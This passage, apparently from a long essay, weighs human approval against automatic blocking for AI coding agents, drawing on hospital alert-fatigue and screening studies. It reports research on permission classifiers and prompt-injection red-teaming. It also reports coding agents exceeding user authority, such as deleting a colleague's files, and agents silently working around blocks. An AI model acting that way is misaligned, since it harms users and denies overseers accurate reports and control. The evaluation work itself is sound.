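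The 89% figure is also incomplete, because the experiment did not count how many harmless commands auto mode would have stopped. A classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### Harm in ordinary sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from users who had agreed to let the company analyse their data. An AI model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. It also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

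These sessions lack the experiment's artificial setting, but nobody assigned users to the two modes at random. Anthropic recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. Users who follow that advice will use manual approval for the work where mistakes do the most harm. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the 2.4% would be lower even if people worked equally safely in both modes.

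Outside groups have also attacked the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them, then 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so this result mostly shows that the models themselves resisted the attacks.

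### When the danger depends on what the user meant

Many harmful commands look ordinary and are wrong only because the user didn't want them. In Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

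Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, independently tested that early version of auto mode on AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests they wrote with clear goals but unclear limits. Most of the actions that exceeded the user's authority went ahead, a far worse result than Anthropic had reported for ordinary use. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to their deliberately ambiguous tasks. Part of the problem was that the classifier did not check edits to project files, which agents could use to achieve the same effect.

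In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with newer versions of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets without saying whose files. The benchmark permits deleting only the user's own files, but when an agent proposed to delete a colleague's, the checker approved the deletion.

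The researchers then added the missing limits to each request, such as "only files owned by alex", and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again.

| | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
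| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

With the original requests, the checkers were not measurably more likely to block forbidden actions than permitted ones. They had little way to tell which were forbidden, because 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. When the requests stated the rules, the checkers wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed far fewer actions.

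The agents improved even more than the checkers. When they repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden action in 384 attempts. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex.

These results show that a person can still contribute knowledge that even a better model can't deduce from the command. The engineer may know, for example, that the finance team needs a table or that certain files belong to a colleague. One question about limits at the start would collect that knowledge while the engineer is still thinking about the task, whereas 50 separate prompts probably would not. The high rejection rate for plans is consistent with this, although nobody has tested people on AmPermBench to see whether they would catch what the checkers missed.

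Real users would also state their limits less completely than Yang and colleagues, who took theirs from the benchmark's answer key. Stated limits help only if the monitor enforces them. In one run, Codex's checker approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible.

### Supporting the overseer instead

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws a different conclusion from approval fatigue, arguing that current agents weaken the abilities that oversight requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and asks users to approve each step while they are trying to get the work done. Users start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Over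 months, someone who no longer does the work may also lose the skill needed to judge it.

Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's reactions, so if tired users approve whatever sounds confident, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. The next generation of agents would then be harder to oversee.

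They propose designing agents around the overseer's needs. Developers could let an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together, or have it ask the overseer at high-stakes moments what assumption an approval rests on. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for sheer output. They could also plant known errors in an agent's work and give overseers who miss them a rest or retraining.

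Anthropic's experiment in effect planted errors of this kind. Anthropic treated the testers' 13.6% as a reason to rely on people less, but Mitchell and colleagues could treat it as a measure of how badly permission prompts serve people. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because every tester worked under the conditions that Mitchell and colleagues criticise. It does suggest that rest alone would help little, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Support would have to change what people see and know about the work as well as how tired they are.

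Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. Still, there is some evidence that people adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual, so they were still supervising it.

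The two sides partly agree. Mitchell and colleagues also regard expert attention as scarce, and their remedies include automated checks and limits within which an agent may act without approval. Their paper argues from research in other fields and does not test these remedies on people who oversee agents. If the remedies raised detection well above 13.6%, companies would have a reason to keep people involved in more decisions. For routine commands, the case for automatic blocking is stronger until someone shows such an improvement.

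### A drug alert that blocked the order

Hospitals have tried blocking too, partly because clinicians ignore so many ordinary alerts. *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial of nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, which Brian Strom and colleagues published in 2010. The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients who take both.

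For half of the clinicians, the software refused to process any order that would combine warfarin with the antibiotic. A message told them to stop the antibiotic if they wanted to prescribe warfarin, or to contact the pharmacy if the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could also override the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop" because clinicians can override it, but only by a deliberately inconvenient method. The other half got the hospital's usual phone call from a pharmacist.

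Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% in the comparison group. This difference of about 44 percentage points is far larger than the 9.5-point difference that personal recommendations made in the last of the kidney trials by Wilson's team. The message also recommended what to do, so the block may not explain the whole difference. The effect weakened after the first three months but had not disappeared by the end.

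The ethics board that oversaw the trial stopped it early because four of the 52 patients affected by the blocks had not received a drug they needed on time. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to run the trial, because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want to withhold it from the comparison group.

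The delays did not injure any of the four, and the researchers did not measure how much bleeding the block prevented, so it may have done more good than harm. But the block had looked obviously beneficial, and the researchers discovered its serious drawback only because they checked the patients' treatment every month.

### Appeals and wrongly stopped actions

People need a way to reverse a block. Claude Code notifies the user of a blocked action and lists it on a screen where they can approve another attempt. A user can also give permission in the conversation, but has to name what makes the action dangerous, such as which branch of the project the agent may overwrite. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, the action stays blocked and the agent continues with the rest of its work.

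The appeal should go to a person, because an agent trying to finish its task has a reason to argue. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier reads, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. An engineer who rarely gets appeals can give each one proper attention, provided the message gives enough information to judge it.

The Philadelphia trial shows that having an appeal route isn't always enough. Clinicians could always phone the pharmacist, but the message mentioned an exception only for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, and two of the four delays involved warfarin. An appeal also has to be quick when waiting does harm. A wrongly blocked cleanup can usually wait, but if the monitor wrongly blocks a command to stop a faulty program that is overwriting customers' orders, the company loses more orders every minute.

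If people can easily appeal a block, the monitor can block at a lower probability of danger. The threshold for blocking is calculated in the same way as the threshold for flagging, using the harm of a wrong block instead of the harm of a needless flag. If a wrong block does a tenth as much harm as a missed danger, the monitor should block whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 9%. If a quick appeal reduces the harm of a wrong block to a hundredth of that of a missed danger, the threshold falls to about 1%.

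The company also needs to count how often the monitor stops something it should have allowed. Appeals alone will undercount these mistakes, because agents work around many blocks without telling anyone. In OpenAI's example, the user never had to deal with four of the seven refusals. If one of those four was a mistake, the agent may have done the job more slowly or less well, and nobody would have had a reason to complain. Reviewing a random sample of blocks would find such cases, much as the monthly checks found the patients without warfarin.

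Even a very low error rate can mean that most blocks are wrong. Anthropic's March version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. Suppose a monitor with that error rate also catches 89% of dangerous commands, and 20 commands in 10,000 are dangerous. It would block about 18 dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if the agent only has to try again after a wrong block, but not if the block delays urgent work.

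A test by Yang and colleagues shows why such a count is needed. When they replaced the model behind Claude Code's checker with a stronger one, the number of forbidden actions it approved fell from ten to one out of 24. The stronger model refused to answer whenever the system asked it to examine an action more closely, and Claude Code blocks an action if it gets no answer. These refusals accounted for the entire improvement. In a separate set of 224 permitted actions, the number wrongly blocked rose from 23 to 134.

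## Whether overseers read alerts, and how good their overrides are

A flag protects the company's database only if the engineer reads it and considers that it might be true. People who favour automatic blocking doubt that busy overseers do this. Hospital records show that clinicians override most of the alerts they receive. That could be carelessness, which would support the doubt, or good judgement, because a careful clinician also overrides an alert that is wrong. Somebody has to check the patient's records to tell which.

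Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. The share of those overrides that reviewers approved varied even more, from 29.4% in one study to 100% in another. The table gives the range for five common types of alert.

| What the alert warns about | Share that clinicians overrode | Share of overrides that reviewers approved |
|---|---|---|
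| Patient has an allergy to the drug | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Patient already takes this drug or a similar one | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose is unusual | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Two drugs interact | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Patient's kidneys are too weak for the drug or dose | 74–97% | 12–88% |

*Each range covers the individual study results that the review lists.*

Clinicians often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without a reaction, which is usually a good reason. Their overrides of other alerts are less often appropriate. In one study of outpatient clinics, reviewers approved 92% of overrides of allergy alerts but only 12% for drug interaction alerts. All five studies that looked for harm recorded more adverse drug effects after inappropriate overrides.

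### Two hospitals with opposite problems

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, examined 382 drug alerts from the emergency department of a large hospital in Seoul. Each alert appeared as a line of text on the prescribing screen, and doctors could carry on without answering it. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse compared the alerts with the patients' records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts (92.9%), and the reviewers thought 340 of those overrides (96%) were right.

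The researchers sampled from 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, which they expected to be among the least relevant, so the figure for all the hospital's alerts may have been higher than 7.3%. But other studies have found similar figures. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, 105 of 1,799 alerts (5.8%) were both correct and relevant to the patient. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* reports that about one alert in 11 justified any action before the patient's next regular visit.

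Prescribers in Boston overrode a smaller share of alerts but with much worse judgement. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) studied alerts about drugs that can be unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of 4,120 alerts (78.2%), but reviewers approved only 85 of the 289 overrides they checked (29.4%). More of the checked overrides came from prescribers who overrode most often, but the others did little better. The most common reason given was that the patient had tolerated the drug in the past, and reviewers accepted about a third of these overrides.

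The Boston alerts were probably more worth reading, because their designers had already removed many of the less important ones by switching off warnings about mild kidney impairment. The reviewers may also have applied different standards. Those in Boston agreed with each other almost completely, while those in Seoul often disagreed about whether a doctor had responded correctly. Still, someone who judged the two groups by override rate alone would conclude that the Seoul doctors were the careless ones. The high approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is ambiguous for the same reason.

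Even the override rate can be misleading if it comes straight from a computer log. The Seoul log recorded 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted, but in many of these cases the doctor removed the prescription and then ordered the same drug again within 48 hours. Park and colleagues counted these cases as overrides, and their total implies that at least 155 of the 182 recorded acceptances were actually overrides. An engineer could similarly refuse a deletion when the monitor objects, then let the agent run it an hour later.

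### When nearly every flag is false

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. The monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 5% of the harmless ones. It sends nine true flags and about 500 false ones (0.05 × 9,990), so fewer than 2% of its flags are true. An engineer who dismisses every flag without reading it will be right about 98% of the time but will let through all ten harmful actions.

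When harm is rare, a high rate of correct overrides doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. In the Seoul study, 96% of overrides were correct, yet doctors overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts. If overriding an irrelevant alert is always correct, a doctor who ignored all 382 alerts would have responded correctly to about 93% of them, slightly more than the 92.4% the real doctors achieved. A company that checks its engineers' overrides should also measure the share of true flags they act on. That share was 46% for the Seoul doctors and would be zero for an engineer who dismissed every flag.

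The company can reduce false alarms by building a better monitor or by raising the threshold at which its current monitor flags an action. The next table compares the two options for the same 10,000 actions.

| Harmless actions flagged | False flags | Better monitor: true flags | Better monitor: share of flags that are true | Stricter threshold: true flags | Stricter threshold: share of flags that are true |
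|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8% | 7.3 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 4.3 | 30% |

*The columns for a stricter threshold assume that the monitor gives every action a risk score, and that the scores of harmless and harmful actions form two bell curves of equal width.*

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% still leaves more than nine in ten flags false, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one. At 0.1%, the flags become worth reading, but if the company reaches that rate by raising the threshold, the monitor misses more than half of the harmful actions.

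That loss may be worth accepting, because detecting a problem does no good if the engineer ignores the flag. Suppose the engineer acts on one true flag in five with the loose threshold, which raises 500 false flags, and on nine in ten with the strict one, which raises ten. The engineer would then stop an average of 1.8 harmful actions with the loose threshold and 3.9 with the strict one. In this example, the strict threshold prevents more harm if it makes the engineer slightly more than twice as likely to act on a true flag.

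A needless flag makes the next real one easier to miss. The earlier formula for setting a threshold left this out and treated the harm of a needless flag as a fixed amount, such as a minute of the engineer's time. A company that makes the same omission will set its threshold too low.

### Why people stop responding

Two explanations of alert fatigue lead to different remedies. People may receive too many alerts to pick out the useful ones, or they may get used to an alert and stop noticing it. A company could address the first problem by sending fewer alerts and the second by changing how the alerts look.

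*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) compared these explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders, while acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

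Overload was the better explanation for the clinicians' records. For each additional reminder they received per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. Acceptance was also 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats. After overriding a drug alert, clinicians overrode its repeats 99.9% of the time. The number of patients they saw made no measurable difference to acceptance.

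The researchers found little sign that familiarity alone was to blame. They followed six new reminders from the month of their introduction, and only one, for flu vaccination, showed an early peak and then a decline. Patients who came late in the flu season had probably already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to one type of alert fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

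These comparisons are between clinicians, so they do not prove that sending the same person one more reminder would have the same effect. The researchers also did not check whether the overrides were right. But the comparisons suggest a plausible mechanism called probability matching, in which people respond to an alarm about as often as it is real. In the example with 509 flags, the engineer would investigate about nine. If true and false flags looked alike, the engineer would have about a 15% chance of picking at least one true flag.

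Ancker and colleagues recommend reducing repeats, which an AI monitor could do by storing the engineer's last answer. If the engineer has explained that an old job still reads `orders_archive` without needing to, the monitor need not flag that job again. But the first answer may have been wrong. In Boston, reviewers approved only about 36% of the overrides that concerned renewed prescriptions, so hiding repeats there would have hidden many warnings that deserved a response. The monitor should at least flag the job again when the facts change, for example when a second program starts to read the table.

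### Tiers, interruptions and reasons

Hospitals have tried several other remedies. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that severity tiers, required reasons for overrides and software that learns which alerts to suppress have all been feasible in single-site studies. Feasibility at one site is weak evidence that a remedy works, and the evidence for each is uneven.

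The most striking figures for severity tiers come from Paterno and colleagues' comparison of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions, described in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review (DUR)*. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts by severity, and 34% at the one that did not. But nobody assigned the tiers at random, so the hospitals may have differed in other ways. Clinicians at the first hospital may also have been unable to refuse the most severe alerts, since they accepted every one. If so, the comparison is evidence for blocking as much as for tiers.

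A severe label doesn't guarantee that people will act on an alert. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed the overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, so most of the overrides were probably reasonable. One combination of blood thinners accounted for half of the alerts.

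Such labels reflect how severe the harm would be but not how likely it is for this patient. A monitor that put every possible loss of data in its top tier would make the same mistake, because its tiers should depend on both severity and likelihood.

Interrupting people only for the worst problems follows from the same idea, since an interruption takes attention whether or not the alert is right. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of devices that track patients' vital signs, describes staff who ignored frequent false alarms or disabled them. But the Seoul alerts never interrupted anyone, and doctors missed more than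 half of the relevant ones, so alerts of that kind suit problems that an overseer can miss without serious harm.

Removing poor alerts also helps, though perhaps not by much. Ancker and colleagues mention a hospital that removed irrelevant alerts and saw pharmacists' override rate fall from 93% to 86%. Tailoring the rules to one kind of ward may do more for patients. *Barriers and facilitators for intensive care nurses* cites a study in which a drug-interaction system customised for intensive care led to fewer potentially harmful drug combinations and shorter stays.

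Asking people for a reason when they override an alert is meant to make them think first. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily giving a reason becomes routine. At two hospitals in Riyadh, clinicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. Many were trivial. For example, a doctor who combined tablets of different strengths to make a 9 mg dose of warfarin could trigger several warnings about duplicate drugs.

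The Riyadh software required a reason for each override, but its menu included "no overridden reason selected", which clinicians chose for 37.7% of overrides. For another 43.3%, they chose "physician approved override", which does not explain the decision. Clinicians rarely typed their own reasons, and 68% of those they typed were nonsense such as "CCCC". Although the recorded reasons were poor, reviewers approved 79.5% of a sample of 307 overrides.

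The reviews by Roshanov's and Van de Velde's teams differ on whether requiring a reason or response improves care. A reason is still useful if somebody checks it later. A colleague can verify "The invoicing program moved to a new table on Monday", but few engineers will write a reason like that 500 times a day. The company would do better to ask for one only when someone overrides a flag in the top tier.

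### Red alerts in Nairobi

Most of these studies concern software that applies fixed rules, but Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI system that reads the clinician's notes during a visit and comments on them. Most of the care at Penda is provided by clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. They treat everything from coughs to chest pain.

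Penda introduced the system, AI Consult, in February 2024. Clinicians had to click a button to get advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined its use from July to September 2024. Clinicians asked for advice in 46.8% of visits. They made no changes in response to the advice in 62% of a sample of 1,469 visits where they had asked for the system's most comprehensive advice.

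Clinicians also seemed to follow the wrong advice. Reviewers found safety concerns in the original notes of 547 visits, and the advice led clinicians to remove some or all of the risk in 118 of them, about 22%. The advice itself was harmful in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it fully or partly in 58% of those. Part of this gap may not reflect poor judgement. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, they found that the AI had often just endorsed a mistake the clinician had already made. A clinician could "follow" that advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice usually meant changing the plan.

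In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checks the notes automatically each time the clinician finishes a section, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing. Yellow and red messages explain the concern and suggest what to do, so AI Consult both flags and recommends, but the clinician doesn't have to change anything.

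*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the considerable work needed to make these alerts usable. Penda first planned to check the notes when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back. Early versions also raised a red alert whenever the patient's history was incomplete. Avoiding those alerts would have required far longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally wrote, so the team relaxed that threshold but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. The team added the green tick because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear.

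Penda then gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits from January to April 2025. For clinicians without access, the software ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown, so the researchers could compare how often visits in each group ended with a serious concern unresolved, which Penda called "left in red".

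At first the alerts made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended in red in both groups, although Penda's reviewers thought the alerts were generally good. In March Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic coached the others and discussed real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Managers told clinicians how often their visits ended in red and how they compared with their peers, which surprised many of them. Penda also taught clinicians to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, so they could act on alerts in time. The share of visits ending in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others.

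To see whether care improved, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. The table shows how much less often they found errors in the AI group.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
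| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

Coaching may not explain all of the improvement. During the first month, Penda also adjusted the alerts and cut the average response time to under three seconds, after finding that slow replies often came too late to use. The clinicians also had more practice by March. But the results show that people who ignore good alerts in January may act on them in April.

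Clinicians also learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came up red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Towards the end of the study, though, the clinicians who left the most visits in red began to do worse again.

The alerts took time to deal with. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 minutes without it. An engineer who supervises a dozen agents would notice a similar increase.

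The size of the benefit is uncertain. OpenAI, whose model the system used, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The physicians agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors. They also judged care from the notes, and AI Consult encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The left-in-red rate has a similar weakness, because a clinician could turn an alert yellow by adding a sentence to the notes without changing the treatment.

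The study also did not find a clear benefit for patients. Eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call.

### Better decisions, similar outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed almost immediately and was designed mainly to measure patients' health. The trial ran at Penda's 16 clinics from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers. About half of the officers had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care or suffering from a missed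 diagnosis.

When a panel of expert doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, clinicians with AI Consult had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

Those percentages make AI Consult look slightly harmful, but the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 suggests a benefit. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians, which matters because the two groups were distributed unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the raw percentages partly reflect where patients were treated. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not establish a benefit.

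The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts, and its verdicts suggest that reading the alerts was not the main problem.

| | Share of the 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|
| Advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Panel thought the clinician's response was justified | 28.4% |

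The Nairobi results are nearly the reverse of those from the emergency department in Seoul, where most alerts were irrelevant and most responses were right. The Nairobi clinicians at least partly acted on more than three-quarters of the red alerts, but the panel usually thought their response fell short. An override rate would not show this, because it counts a half-followed alert as either accepted or rejected. If a monitor warns that a command will delete live data and that the last backup is nine days old, an engineer who makes a new backup but still runs the command has also responded only in part.

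Unlike the managers in the earlier study, the organisers offered no extra incentives to follow the advice, which may have weakened its effect. The trial was also too small to detect a modest improvement. The organisers had planned to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but if AI Consult reduced failures by 13%, in line with the drop in treatment errors, the rate would fall only to about 1.7%. As in the kidney-injury trials, better decisions may have helped too few patients to show up in the results. Later simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organisers decided not to extend the trial.

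## Whether overseers stop looking for what the monitor misses

Penda's clinicians had a red alert to act on or ignore, but when a monitor misses a problem, the overseer gets no message and has to find the problem in work that seems to have passed a check. If people check less because they have a monitor, they may miss some problems they would have caught without it.

Rewording the monitor's messages can't solve this, because a monitor that flags the risk to `orders_archive` and one that recommends refusing the command would both send nothing about the quarterly refund records. People who favour flags want to keep the engineer thinking, but a flag can only do that for the commands it appears on.

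### Responding to alarms and relaxing without them

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes two responses to a warning system, compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler explain in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* that compliance is the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance is the tendency not to act when there is no alert. Reliance in this sense is narrower than over-reliance, which also covers following a wrong alarm.

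In theory, compliance should depend on how many flags are true, and reliance on how many unflagged actions are harmless. In the earlier example of 10,000 actions, fewer than 2% of the monitor's flags are true, so the engineer has good reason to doubt each one. Only one of the roughly 9,490 unflagged actions is harmful, so the engineer also has good reason to relax when there is no flag.

Overseers who relax take a greater risk when the monitor's misses cluster in one kind of work. For example, a monitor that reads only the past month's log will miss nearly every table that people use once a quarter. An unflagged command to delete such a table is far more dangerous than the average unflagged action, although both look the same to the engineer.

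If compliance and reliance were independent, false alarms would only make people ignore alarms, and misses would only make them check more when no alarm appeared. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether false alarms do more damage than misses, and found that misses affected only reliance, while false alarms reduced both. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked where people looked as they flew simulated drones. Some had an aid that was 60% reliable and prone to false alerts, and others had an equally reliable one prone to misses. The results were consistent with Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance.

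Radiologists came closer to the theory in one respect. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, they took a tool's false-alarm rate into account when the tool reported cancer but not when it reported no cancer.

If false alarms make engineers rely less on a monitor, a company that cuts false alarms to reduce alert fatigue may make omission errors more likely, because its engineers may check less when no flag appears.

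### What a missing drug alert costs

By the omission rates that Lyell and colleagues measured among medical students (8% with a correct alert, 78% with a missing one and 49% without the software), whether prescribing software helps overall depends on how many dangerous drugs it catches. If it catches a share *c*, the percentage that students miss is

8.3 × *c* + 77.8 × (1 − *c*).

The next table compares this with what would happen if students still caught as many of the software's misses as they do working alone.

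| Dangerous drugs the software catches | Students miss, at the measured rates | Students would miss if they checked as well as they do alone |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 49% | 32% |
| 70% | 29% | 21% |
| 90% | 15% | 12% |
| 99% | 9.0% | 8.7% |

At these rates, the software prevents more omissions than it causes if it catches more than about 41% of the dangerous drugs. Reduced checking raises the error rate by about three percentage points when the software catches 90%, and by very little when it catches 99%.

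Students may do worse with good software than the measured rates suggest. Lyell and colleagues note that people become worse at detecting failures when automation is highly accurate, and here the alerts were wrong in half of the scenarios that had them. But even if students missed every danger that the software missed, they would miss only about 17% in total with software that caught 90%, which is still far better than 49%. Omission errors are therefore a weak reason to do without a monitor, though they are a reason to find out what it misses.

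The 78% figure also doesn't isolate how people respond to a missing alert, because in every scenario where the software missed the dangerous drug, it raised a false alert about a safe one. Some students may have dealt with that alert and stopped looking. An engineer could do the same if the monitor flags a harmless line in a script and misses a dangerous one further down.

Interruptions and longer lists of medicines made no measurable difference to either kind of error. But the longer lists may not have made the task much harder, because students working without the software were not significantly more likely to miss a dangerous drug when the list was longer.

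### Cancers without a mark

Breast screening provides a closer test of how people respond when a monitor flags nothing. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer, and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied a version that placed about two marks on the average case, most of them false. A case with no marks was unusual, and readers could easily take it as a sign that the woman did not have cancer.

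The researchers assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers. The software had missed 20 of the cancers. It had put no marks on nine of those cases and had marked the wrong place in the other 11. Twenty readers who knew the software from an earlier trial examined the cases with its marks. Nineteen other readers later examined the same cases without the marks.

| Case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
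|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Readers with the software caught fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as readers without it. Six of the 30 cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. Excluding those six, the share of unmarked cancers caught rises to 33% with the software and 54% without it, and the difference remains highly significant.

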